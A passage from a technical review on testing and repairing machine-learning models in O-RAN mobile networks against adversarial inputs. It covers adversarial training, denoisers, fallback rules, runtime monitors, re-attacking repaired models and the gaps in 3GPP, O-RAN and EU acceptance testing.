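Each group of failures needs a diagnosis before anyone changes the model, because retraining does not fix an outdated load report or a base station that does not act on a correct prediction.

### Tracing one failure to its cause

Suppose a test log contains the beam-prediction failure from the introduction, in which the best beam was 12 and the model chose 41. The phone had measured beams 6, 14, 22, 30, 38, 46, 54 and 62, and the fuzzer had changed all eight readings by up to 3 dB. An engineer could proceed as follows:

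1. Load the logged model version and send it the altered readings five times, then the original ones. It should choose 41 every time for the altered readings and 12 for the originals. If the choice varies, timing or leftover data may be involved.
2. Restore the readings one at a time, as when preparing failures for grouping, and keep only the changes that the failure needs.
3. Shrink the remaining changes in steps of 1 dB, the resolution of the phone's reports.

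The failure may still occur when the only changes left are a 1 dB decrease on beam 14 and a 1 dB increase on beam 38. Restoring the readings in another order might leave a different pair, so several orders are worth trying. If a network with 40 phones fails, removing half of the phones at a time, then a quarter, usually takes fewer simulations than removing them one by one.

The reduced failure is small enough for a few direct checks:

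| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the input sent with the input the model received | They differ | Preprocessing |
| Ask whether a real phone could send these readings | It could not | Missing input check |
| Look up similar cases in the training data | Few cases, or wrong labels | Data |
| | Many cases with correct labels | Model |
| Replace the model's output with beam 12 | Service is still poor | Control logic |

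A change of 1 dB is within normal measurement error, so any input check that rejected it would also reject legitimate phones. In this example, the repair has to come from the data, the model or a fallback.

Measuring the error after each stage also helps in a longer chain. Zhai and colleagues did this for their attack on channel feedback. Without an attack, the error was 0.5% of the channel's energy in the phone's channel estimate and 8% in the base station's reconstruction, so compression caused most of the error. Under attack, the figures were 191% and 121%. Most of the damage was therefore present before the estimate reached the neural network, and protecting the pilots would address it more directly than retraining the network.

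### Retraining the model

Adversarial training chooses model parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

In practice, an attack such as PGD approximates the inner maximum. Ten-step PGD adds ten gradient computations to each training step, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computation. Sanon and colleagues quote far higher figures, so a vendor should measure the increase for itself.

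Wireless researchers adopted the method early, often with weak tests. Kuzlu, Catak and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Streamlit-based Artificial Intelligence Trust Platform for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* that the method reduced a beamforming model's error under FGSM, an attack they considered weak.

Zhai and colleagues updated their attack throughout training, taking two attack steps for every training step of the feedback model. They compared this with three other kinds of training by running a new attack on each finished model. The reconstruction error was 176% with ordinary training, 171% with added random noise, 130% with one fixed attack and 60% with the updated attack. Random noise hardly helped, which makes sense because the attack's strength came from its structure.

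The repair raised the model's error without an attack from 5.9% to 9.4%. Training on attacked pilots alone raised it to 18.5% and gave no better protection. The increase also depends on the radio channel, and there was none when the attacker had no direct path to the phone.

In the main comparison, retraining halved the error under attack but recovered less than a fifth of the lost data rate. The rate rose from 2.43 to 2.59 bits per second per hertz, compared with 3.29 without an attack. Zhai and colleagues also trained a separate model for each attacker channel and power they tested, which a vendor could not do for an unknown attacker.

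The loss of accuracy can be larger in other fields. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones. On unperturbed images, their average accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models of the same or similar architecture, depending on the data set and perturbation budget. These figures do not apply to radio models, but they are a good reason to report a model's accuracy both before and after repair.

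Defensive distillation takes less computation. It trains a second model on the probabilities that the first model outputs. During training, both models divide their raw scores by a temperature $T$, which makes these probabilities less extreme. In deployment, the temperature returns to 1. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 200 points. With $T=100$ in training, that lead shrinks to 2, which gives the correct class a probability of 88%. In deployment, the wrong class has a probability of about $e^{-200}$, which a 32-bit number stores as zero. The gradient of the usual loss is therefore zero, and FGSM leaves the input unchanged.

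Changing the temperature does not move the decision boundary, which lies where the two raw scores are equal. An attack that uses the raw scores, such as C&W, can still use their gradient. This may partly explain why distillation protected the O-RAN interference detector so poorly.

### Cleaning and checking the inputs

A denoiser tries to remove the perturbation before the signal reaches the model. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for modulation recognition. It is trained without adversarial examples, by mixing clean signals with random noise and having a network predict the clean signal. Compared with adversarial training, accuracy was at least 20.6% higher in relative terms under PGD attacks and 10.2% higher on clean signals. Under strong attacks of kinds not used in the adversarial training, it was at least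 39.7% higher.

The denoiser has a strength setting that must be high enough to remove the perturbation but low enough not to damage the signal. Stronger attacks needed a higher setting, but the strength of the next attack is unknown at the receiver, so Liu and colleagues used one fixed value.

The feasibility rules that limit the fuzzer can also serve as input checks when the inputs are tables of measurements. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) proposes checking both the meaning of KPMs and their behaviour over time. Such checks need little computation, but they catch only infeasible or unusual reports.

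Learned detectors go further, although a high average detection rate can hide attacks that they mostly miss. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a detector raised only two false alarms on 39,058 clean windows of traffic and missed 111 of 39,058 adversarial windows. However, it caught only 28% and 24% of the adversarial windows for two kinds of scan on one device.

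Making a detector more sensitive usually causes more false alarms. *Devilray* (2026) tested improved detectors of fake base stations on unseen variants. One type of detector's detection rate rose from 50.8% to 95.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 1.4% to 5.3%. Another type's detection rate rose from 27% to 63.3%, while its false alarm rate rose from 4.7% to 8.8%.

### Limiting what a controller may do

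Limits on actions work even when nobody knows why the model failed. A rule could stop a power-saving rApp from switching off a cell while neighbouring cells are busy, whatever its model outputs. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-stage version of this approach for O-RAN. Fixed rules first correct any action that exceeds a resource budget or another hard limit. If the corrected action still threatens a slice's service, the controller uses a past decision that worked in a similar situation.

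A strict limit reduces flexibility because it also blocks unusual actions that would have helped. Limits also work only if the application obeys them. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) proposes reducing the permissions of an application whose software has been altered, or removing the application from the control loop.

### A fallback rule and its false alarms

A fallback hands the decision to a conventional algorithm when something looks wrong. *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (Wang and Sahay, 2025) does this for detecting a signal and finding its direction. A neural network answers quickly, and the receiver carries on with that answer. A slower statistical test then checks it, and if the two disagree, the receiver starts again with the test's answer. The final answer is therefore always the test's, and the network adds only speed, which an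 attacker can remove by forcing constant disagreement.

Assume that the beam predictor's choice gives 6.7 bits per second per hertz normally and 1.0 under attack. The conventional method uses the strongest of the eight measured beams, which gives 4.7. The base station raises an alarm when the chosen beam turns out to be more than 3 dB weaker than the strongest measured one. It then uses the conventional method for 50 decisions before trying the model again.

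Suppose brief fading causes a false alarm on 1% of good decisions. The model then runs for 100 decisions on average before each false alarm, and the share of decisions made in fallback is

$$\frac{50}{100+50}\approx 33\%.$$

The average rate drops to $6.7-0.33\times(6.7-4.7)\approx6.0$, so false alarms reduce capacity by 10%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the rate Wang and Sahay set for their detection test, the fallback would handle 71% of decisions.

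Requiring two alarms in a row makes false alarms much rarer, with a pair occurring only once in about 10,100 decisions if false alarms are independent. The last column below shows the fraction of time an attack would have to be under way for each rule to do more good than harm, assuming that the check catches every bad beam.

| Rule | Decisions in fallback, no attack | Rate, no attack | Rate under attack | Break-even attack time |
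|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 0% | 6.70 | 1.00 | – |
| One alarm | 33% | 6.03 | 4.63 | 16% |
| Two alarms in a row | 0.5% | 6.69 | 4.56 | 0.3% |
| Always conventional | 100% | 4.70 | 4.70 | 35% |

False alarms are rarely independent; for example, a passing lorry can block a beam for several decisions. If half of them repeat at the next decision, the two-alarm rule puts about 20% of decisions in fallback instead of 0.5%. The tester should therefore measure false alarms on continuous recordings, not on shuffled samples.

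An attacker can also exploit the fallback rule. Disturbing two decisions in every 52 keeps the network in fallback almost permanently and reduces its capacity by about a third. The network would lose much more without a fallback, but this attack takes only 4% of the effort.

### When the fallback cannot trust its own measurements

The rule above fails if the phone reports false beam strengths. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a general condition for a monitor that leaves the learned controller alone until the network nears an unsafe state. If an attacker controls $q$ measurements, the monitor must be able to determine the safety-relevant quantity from those that remain after any $2q$ are removed. For example, if an attacker controls one of three independent counters of a cell's load, the two correct counters still agree, but if there are only two counters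 and they read 40% and 95%, the monitor can't tell which is false. The exact result assumes noiseless measurements.

The number of false measurements the monitor can tolerate also depends on what it protects. In Al-Eryani's example network, it could tolerate one if it needed the full state, two if it only had to recognise an outage in a cell, and three if it watched only the total load. Adding three counters that phones could not influence raised the limit from two to six. An operator may therefore gain more from moving a few measurements inside the base station than from using a better detector. These checks don't stop an attacker who creates real load and reports it truthfully, but the fallback can still limit the consequences.

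A fallback also has to act in time. Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, simulated one cell whose conditions changed just as a new model took over, using 150 trained policies. Keeping the new model gave a total service shortfall of 47.0 units, while returning to the old one when performance crossed a threshold gave 20.5. Nearly all of this benefit disappeared when the command to return arrived five control steps late, which gave a shortfall of 46.3. Kumar does not specify how long a step lasts, so the results cannot be converted into a deadline in milliseconds. Kumar sensibly recommends that each device keep a conventional method that it can start by itself, since an attacker could forge or block a remote command.

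A performance threshold can also miss that a model no longer suits its environment. In a simulation in *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN*, a channel-compression model's score could rise when the model moved to an environment it was not trained for, because the new channels were simpler. Switching to the right model would still have improved the score by about 10%. A monitor that compares current inputs with the training data can detect such a change in environment.

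### The energy cost of a defence

In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the electricity used by one defence. Despite the paper's title, they trained ResNet-32, an image classifier, on 50,000 small pictures from the CIFAR-10 data set and used no network data. The attack poisoned the training data, so the results do not cover defences against adversarial inputs.

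The defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training data into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a vote among the models. Each poisoned example can then influence only one vote. Using more parts reduces each example's influence further but leaves each model with less training data. The team chose 15 parts, which kept accuracy at around 80%. The attack's targeted errors stayed below 1% with up to 15% of the data poisoned, but reached 28% with 40% poisoned.

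In measurements of power per process on desktop computers, training with 500 parts used over 200 watt-hours more than training with 15, an increase of more than 10%, and accuracy was only about 50%. The share of poisoned data had no clear effect on energy use.

These figures compare two settings of the same defence. The paper gives no energy figure for training without it, so readers can't calculate how much energy the defence added. It also gives no separate figure for the energy used to run the trained models. That could matter more in an xApp, where 15 models would have to vote on every decision, day and night. A vendor should measure the energy per training run and per decision, with and without the defence.

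### Attacking the repaired model

Replaying the old attack tests only whether the repair stops that attack. In the study by Zhai and colleagues, the original attack caused an error of 121% before the repair and 44% after it. A new attack optimised against the repaired model caused an error of 59%, so the repair still helped, but less than the replay suggested.

Some defences fail completely under this kind of test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied mainly on denying attackers a useful gradient, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training was among the approaches that held up, although its accuracy under attack was only 47%.

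They describe three ways in which a defence can hide the gradient, each with its own remedy:

| How the defence hides the gradient | Example in a network | How the tester gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| A step has no usable derivative | Rounding measurements | Run the real step forwards, but use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| The defence is random | Adding fresh noise to each input | Average the gradient over many random draws |
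| A long computation shrinks or inflates the gradient | Repeated denoising | Rewrite the problem so that the gradient avoids the long computation |

Rounding stops PGD by making the gradient zero, but it does not make the model robust. A change from −91.4 to −91.6 dBm still moves the rounded value by a full decibel, and an attacker can give PGD a usable direction by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding.

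The warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list largely match the signs of a badly tuned attack described earlier. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a model can show none of these signs and still be vulnerable. Some denoisers do resist attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested image defences that compress and reconstruct the input. One failed under attacks designed to get around its hidden gradients, while another kept much of its accuracy.

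By this standard, the evidence for some of the repairs above is incomplete. Liu and colleagues define the attack against the classifier alone and don't mention the denoiser in front of it. An attacker who knows about the denoiser would compute gradients through both. Wang and Sahay built their perturbations against the neural network, although a statistical test makes the final decision. They prove that a small perturbation changes the test's input only slightly, but a slight change can still flip a decision near the threshold. The tester should attack the whole repaired system and run a separate search for inputs that trigger its fallback unnecessarily.

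### Splitting the failures and searching again

If retraining uses all the known failures, none are left for testing whether the model learned anything general. Splitting them at random is not enough, because near-copies of the same failure would end up in both the retraining and test sets.

Suppose a search found 200 failures in 12 groups. The tester could set aside three whole groups, with 40 failures in total. Of the 160 failures in the other nine groups, 120 could go into the retraining set and 40 into the regression set, with all variants of one starting state kept in the same set. The regression set also needs ordinary cases that the old model handled well.

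- If only the 120 retraining failures disappear, the model has memorised them.
- If the 40 related failures disappear too, the repair covers those causes.
- If the three unseen groups also improve, the repair has some wider effect.

A held-back failure no longer gives independent evidence once engineers have used it to adjust the model. They can then move it to the retraining data and hold back a new failure in its place.

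An update can also create new weaknesses. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, found that newer image models that were more robust overall still failed on some inputs that their predecessors had withstood. If an old model withstands attacks on 600 of 1,000 inputs and its replacement on 650, the replacement may have fixed 120 failures and introduced 70 new ones, and those 70 could all come from the same busy cell. Angioni and colleagues reduce such losses by penalizing the new model during training when it departs from the old one on attacks that the old one resisted.

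To count the lost inputs, they run a new attack against each model, because a stored perturbation aimed at the old decision boundary may miss the new one. The regression set therefore cannot replace a fresh search after an update, whether the update is retraining or a change in numerical precision, preprocessing or the fallback threshold. The new search should use at least as many evaluations as the one that found the original failures, since a shorter search would probably find fewer even if the repair had no effect.

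## What acceptance tests require and what they lack

A repaired xApp that withstands a new search for adversarial inputs still has to pass the buyer's acceptance tests. As of late 2026, these tests can show that its software package is genuine, that its interfaces reject malformed messages, and that the network around it performs well. The published 3GPP and O-RAN documents give operators much less help in testing how the model responds when phones send plausible but false measurements.

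### The gap in 2022

As early as 2020, in *Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens*, Usama, Mitra and colleagues urged the industry to make robustness a condition for putting a model into a live network. They attacked three models for radio tasks, including a learned receiver whose accuracy fell from 95% to nearly 80% during the attack and recovered afterwards. They advised testers to state the attacker's abilities and the measure of success, use the strongest known attack, and allow for an attacker who adapts to the defence.

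Two years later, Tang and colleagues found no such tests in the standards. 3GPP's procedures covered radio emissions, signalling and expected performance. The O-RAN specifications described several ways to train a model but no way to test the controllers that run it. O-RAN's end-to-end tests covered function, performance, security, load and stress but treated the whole system as a black box. A steering policy that sends phones to a distant cell could pass such a test if the test traffic was light enough for that cell to carry.

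The end-to-end specification reached version 10 in July 2026. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026), a summary by the industry body that writes the specifications, still describes it as testing the system "as a black box". Most of the progress since 2022 has been in other documents.

| Document or scheme | Crashes | Ordinary performance | Adversarial behaviour | Whom it binds |
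|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP Release 19 radio AI functions | No | Yes | No | Makers that claim to support a function |
| 3GPP security assurance | Yes | No | No | Makers that seek assurance under a scheme |
| O-RAN security tests | Yes | Recovery from floods of messages | No test in the June 2025 text | Makers that seek certification, or whose contract cites the tests |
| O-RAN security requirements | Yes | No | Defences required, no pass mark in the published summary | Makers that claim compliance |
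| O-RAN end-to-end tests | Partly, through stress tests | Yes | No | Makers that seek an O-RAN badge |
| GSMA equipment assurance | Yes | No | No | Nobody, unless a buyer or a state demands it |
| ETSI baseline for AI security | No specific test | No | Security testing in general | Nobody, unless a contract or law cites it |
| EU AI Act | No | Accuracy, for high-risk systems | Yes, for high-risk systems | Providers of those systems, by law |
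| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security testing in general | No | Not named | Makers of connected products, by law |

### Tests for crashes

3GPP's *TS 33.117* (2025), a catalogue of general security tests for network equipment, lists robustness and fuzz testing next to port scanning and vulnerability scanning. 3GPP's *TS 33.523* (2025), which covers base stations split into separate units, has its own clause on robustness and fuzz testing, and in both documents this testing is protocol fuzzing.

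ETSI's *O-RAN Security Test Specifications* (2025), which republishes O-RAN's version 7, lists protocols to fuzz, including those on the E2 and A1 interfaces. Most other tests in the document have a numbered procedure and an expected result, but the fuzzing clause has neither. It advises testers to record the tool, its version and settings, and any input that causes unexpected behaviour. The vendor or operator decides when to stop, based on its own assessment of risk.

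One test in the same document does check whether an xApp rejects web script sent in place of a normal value. A false reading from a phone, such as −85 dBm when the true value is −91 dBm, would pass this check because the number has the right format and lies within the normal range.

The document also has a chapter on machine-learning security, which lists uses of AI such as traffic steering and beam management. Its only test heading, "ML Data Poisoning", is followed by the single word "Void". By July 2026, the O-RAN specification had reached version 13. The additions that O-RAN ALLIANCE lists for that version cover link encryption, certificates, malformed fronthaul packets and logging, but not machine learning. A version in between could have added a machine-learning test, so an operator should check the version named in its contract.

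Denial-of-service tests are a better model for learned components. A device may stop serving requests during a flood of messages, but it fails the test if it does not return to a working state afterwards. The document gives five minutes as an example recovery limit for the central unit. A test of a steering policy could set a similar limit on the time until users get normal service again.

### Tests of ordinary performance

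For the radio functions in Release 19, 3GPP specified ways to check whether a model suits current conditions and how well it performs. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* distinguishes these quick checks from slower management functions, which cover a model's whole life. Release 20 continues this work and, according to Taksande and colleagues, includes studies of performance monitoring and of how to evaluate a model's correctness at the application layer.

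These mechanisms are designed for models that meet unfamiliar conditions or get worse over time. They could also reveal an attack that visibly lowers performance, unless they rely on the same false reports as the model.

Even ordinary performance is hard to judge consistently without a standard data set or baseline, and Gao and colleagues still consider this an open problem after Release 19. A vendor that compares its beam predictor with a weak conventional method can report a large gain even if the predictor isn't good.

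O-RAN has begun to test rApps, starting with their interfaces. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024* announced the first test specification for R1, the interface between rApps and the platform that hosts them. That specification contained one procedure, which checked whether an application could register a service, so an rApp could pass and still switch off the wrong cell. The specification was at version 5 by February 2026, according to O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* (2026).

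Independent laboratories called Open Testing and Integration Centres carry out O-RAN tests. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (I, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme was at an early stage in 2022 but had 21 centres by 2026. The centres test conformance, interoperability between vendors and end-to-end operation. They also host events where participants try out controller applications for energy saving and antenna control. Centres in Singapore and Japan obtained consistent results when they tested the same model of radio unit. Two centres testing a learned xApp would need the same network states, random seeds and reference policies to agree as closely.

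### Required defences without a pass mark

The security requirements have changed the most since 2022. O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) lists adversarial training, robust models, model ensembles, distillation, explainable models and retraining among its mandatory requirements for AI. It also requires protection against data poisoning and controls on who can access a model.

Most items on the published list are techniques, and the list gives no attack, perturbation budget or maximum harm by which to judge them. A vendor could therefore satisfy the wording by training against one weak attack. The list also includes distillation, although it gave the O-RAN interference detector little protection. A requirement to keep harm below a stated level under a stated attack would let vendors choose their own defence and let buyers check whether it works.

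When the O-RAN ALLIANCE polled operators in early 2025, none of their six security priorities was specifically about AI models. The priorities were encrypted interfaces, fronthaul security, product certification, zero-trust architecture, cloud platform security, and certificate management. These priorities are reasonable because an attacker who can alter traffic on an unprotected interface doesn't need a carefully chosen perturbation. The alliance does have a work item on secure AI, which it presents as part of the foundation for 6G.

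Certification is also at an early stage. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, runs the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), in which laboratories test products against 3GPP's assurance specifications. The O-RAN Alliance has set up its own assurance programme with the GSMA. In July 2026, it introduced its first security certificate, for the radio unit, where xApps do not run. The alliance's plans for 2026 also included assurance specifications for the distributed unit and the management system that hosts rApps, but not for the near-real-time RIC, which hosts xApps.

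### Who has to comply

3GPP and O-RAN specifications are industry standards. A product that fails a "mandatory" requirement does not comply with the standard, but nobody has to comply unless a contract, a certification scheme or a law requires it. This remains true when ETSI, the European standards body, publishes the specification. ETSI's copies can also be well out of date. Its *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) contains version 9.1, but O-RAN had reached version 15 by July 2026.

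ETSI's own work on AI security is also voluntary. *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) is an ETSI technical report, a type of document that sets no requirements. ETSI's general baseline for AI security, also from 2025, does require developers to test models as part of a security assessment before release, but it applies to every industry and has no test procedure for mobile networks.

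EU law does bind companies directly. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate measures against adversarial examples, and its high-risk list includes safety components used in operating critical digital infrastructure. A traffic-steering xApp probably falls outside this category, because the act's recitals describe safety components as systems that protect people, property or the physical infrastructure but that the infrastructure can function without. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

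The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, will require makers of connected products to test their products' security regularly, but it does not mention adversarial examples.

### Why outside testing is difficult

Vendors have good reason to keep their models secret, because a competitor could copy the expensive engineering in them and an attacker could use them to run white-box attacks. O-RAN's security requirements also include model confidentiality. Without the model, however, an outside laboratory has to rely on surrogates, which can miss serious weaknesses. One compromise is for the vendor to run the white-box attacks on its own premises while an independent laboratory chooses the inputs, watches the runs and checks the log. Another is to give the laboratory an interface that returns gradients without revealing the parameters. The gradients would still leak information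 about the model, so the vendor would need to limit use of the interface.

Operators are reluctant to share data because measurements can reveal where subscribers go and how busy each site is. Without this data, a laboratory has to rely on simulated networks, which may lack the situations in which the model fails. Sanon and colleagues say that the shortage of real data sets and the limited use of learned models in live networks make the effect of attacks difficult to measure. Instead of sharing data, an operator could run the laboratory's test harness inside its own network and return only the results. It would have to check the results before releasing them, because the exact positions of phones in a state that makes the model fail may be private.

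Vendors need to correct faults quickly, and O-RAN lists retraining among its AI security requirements. But a retrained model may fail on inputs that its predecessor handled well, so the old test result no longer applies. I and colleagues point out that when the model, its host and the base station come from different suppliers, the operator must also find out which version is running after an update or a rollback. They propose that professional test centres repeat their tests after software or model updates.

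Repeating every test after every update could make vendors postpone useful fixes. They could instead run the stored regression cases and a simulated search before each release, and save the slower radio tests for larger changes. An urgent repair could go live before the search, with the conventional fallback ready, provided the vendor completes the search within a fixed time. Models that keep learning during operation have no fixed version to approve, so the operator can either freeze them between tests or limit how far their decisions may move from those of the tested version.

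According to *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, the controller checks an xApp's identity, certificate and package before admitting it, but does not continuously check its behaviour afterwards. A signed xApp could therefore contain harmful code that only becomes active later. The paper compares this with mobile app stores, which have more experience of vetting software and still let malicious apps through.

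Applications from different vendors can also interfere with each other. For example, an energy-saving rApp might switch off a lightly loaded cell just as a traffic-steering xApp sends 20 phones to it. Both applications may have passed their own tests, and neither vendor can fairly be blamed for the other's decision. The operator is best placed to test the combination because it chose it, but it may not know how either model works.

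O-RAN has begun to study such conflicts. Its first report on the near-real-time RIC covered conflicts between xApps that control base stations over E2. In 2026, it published another on conflicts between services on the R1 interface and updated a study of conflicting policies on A1. These reports cover detection and resolution, but operators still have to find out which combinations cause problems. Ten applications form 45 pairs, and each application belongs to nine of them. If vendors update each application every quarter, the 40 updates a year require 360 pair tests. Operators can reduce this number by testing only pairs that control the same cells or use each other's outputs.

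The most general objection to testing is its cost. This is a good reason to match the depth of testing to the risk, as Sanon and colleagues recommend for defences. A beam predictor whose worst error slows one phone for a few milliseconds needs less testing than a steering policy that uses reports from thousands of phones. But an operator needs some evidence about the harm before deciding that a threat is unimportant, so cost is a weak reason to skip testing altogether.

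Interest in a common framework is growing. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *2026.02 IORS* (2026) summarises an open-RAN symposium where one presentation called for validating telecom AI from design through operation to retirement, using both black-box and white-box tests.

### A sample test record

The record below gives invented results for an imaginary traffic-steering xApp in a simulated network of seven cells and 40 phones. "Required" means that the item is mandatory under a current O-RAN document for products that claim compliance, and "proposal" means that it comes from research.

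| Line | Example entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Vendor's signature valid; list of software components supplied | Required |
| Model identity | Digital fingerprints of the model and preprocessing files; controller version | Proposal |
| Permissions | Can read shared measurements but not write them | Required: least privilege |
| Interface test | Malformed messages rejected | Required |
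| Attacker access | Controls 4 of the 40 phones; sees only the service they get | Proposal |
| Feasible inputs | Those phones' signal reports may be wrong by up to 6 dB, in whole decibels, with related values recalculated | Proposal |
| Harm threshold | 5th-percentile throughput of the other 36 phones is at least 5 Mb/s below the best of three reference policies, in at least four of five reruns | Proposal |
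| Methods and budgets | Ten guided searches of 1,000 simulations each; white-box attack by the vendor on 500 stored inputs | Proposal |
| Random baseline | 10,000 simulations with the same rules: 9 failing states | Proposal |
| Failures by cause | 62 failing states from the guided searches: 31 with repeated handovers, 22 with outdated load data, 9 with an overcrowded distant cell; no new cause from the white-box attack | Proposal |
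| Radio confirmation | 20 failing states drawn at random; 12 could be reduced to five phones, and 8 of those recurred over cables | Proposal |
| Retest trigger | Any change to the model, preprocessing, controller software or another application that controls the same cells | Proposal |

The operator should set the harm threshold before the search starts. Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues describe their limits on throughput, fairness and handovers as operator-defined and aligned with 3GPP's service requirements. A contract could include these three limits and the comparison with reference policies.

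The guided searches and the random baseline take 100,000 seconds at five seconds per simulation, or about 28 hours on one machine. The nine failures in the baseline give a 95% upper bound of about 0.16% on the failure rate for randomly chosen false reports. This bound does not apply to reports chosen by a deliberate attacker.

Rerunning the 62 failing states with honest reports would show which ones fail only when there is an attacker. In this example, the 22 states with outdated load data still fail, so these failures could occur on an ordinary busy day and should be fixed first. Checking the phones' reports more strictly would not prevent them.

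The radio line is incomplete because eight of the 20 sampled states needed more than five software phones, the most that the test platform described earlier connected. The tester can run these eight states on an emulated network with the real controller, but the record should describe them as unconfirmed by radio.

A record also needs the exact formulas and the result of every run. Versions of the paper by Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues differ on both. One measures instability by the variance in handovers, and another by the share of phones that changed cells. One gives totals of 8,207 and 6,112 failures for the two methods, and the other gives 8,151 and 6,072. The different totals barely affect the comparison, but in an acceptance test a different formula could decide whether a product passes.

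The vendor and the operator should both keep the full record, including the failing inputs. A copy for other buyers could omit inputs that would help an attacker until the vendor has fixed the fault, but it should still give the number of failures, their causes and the version tested.
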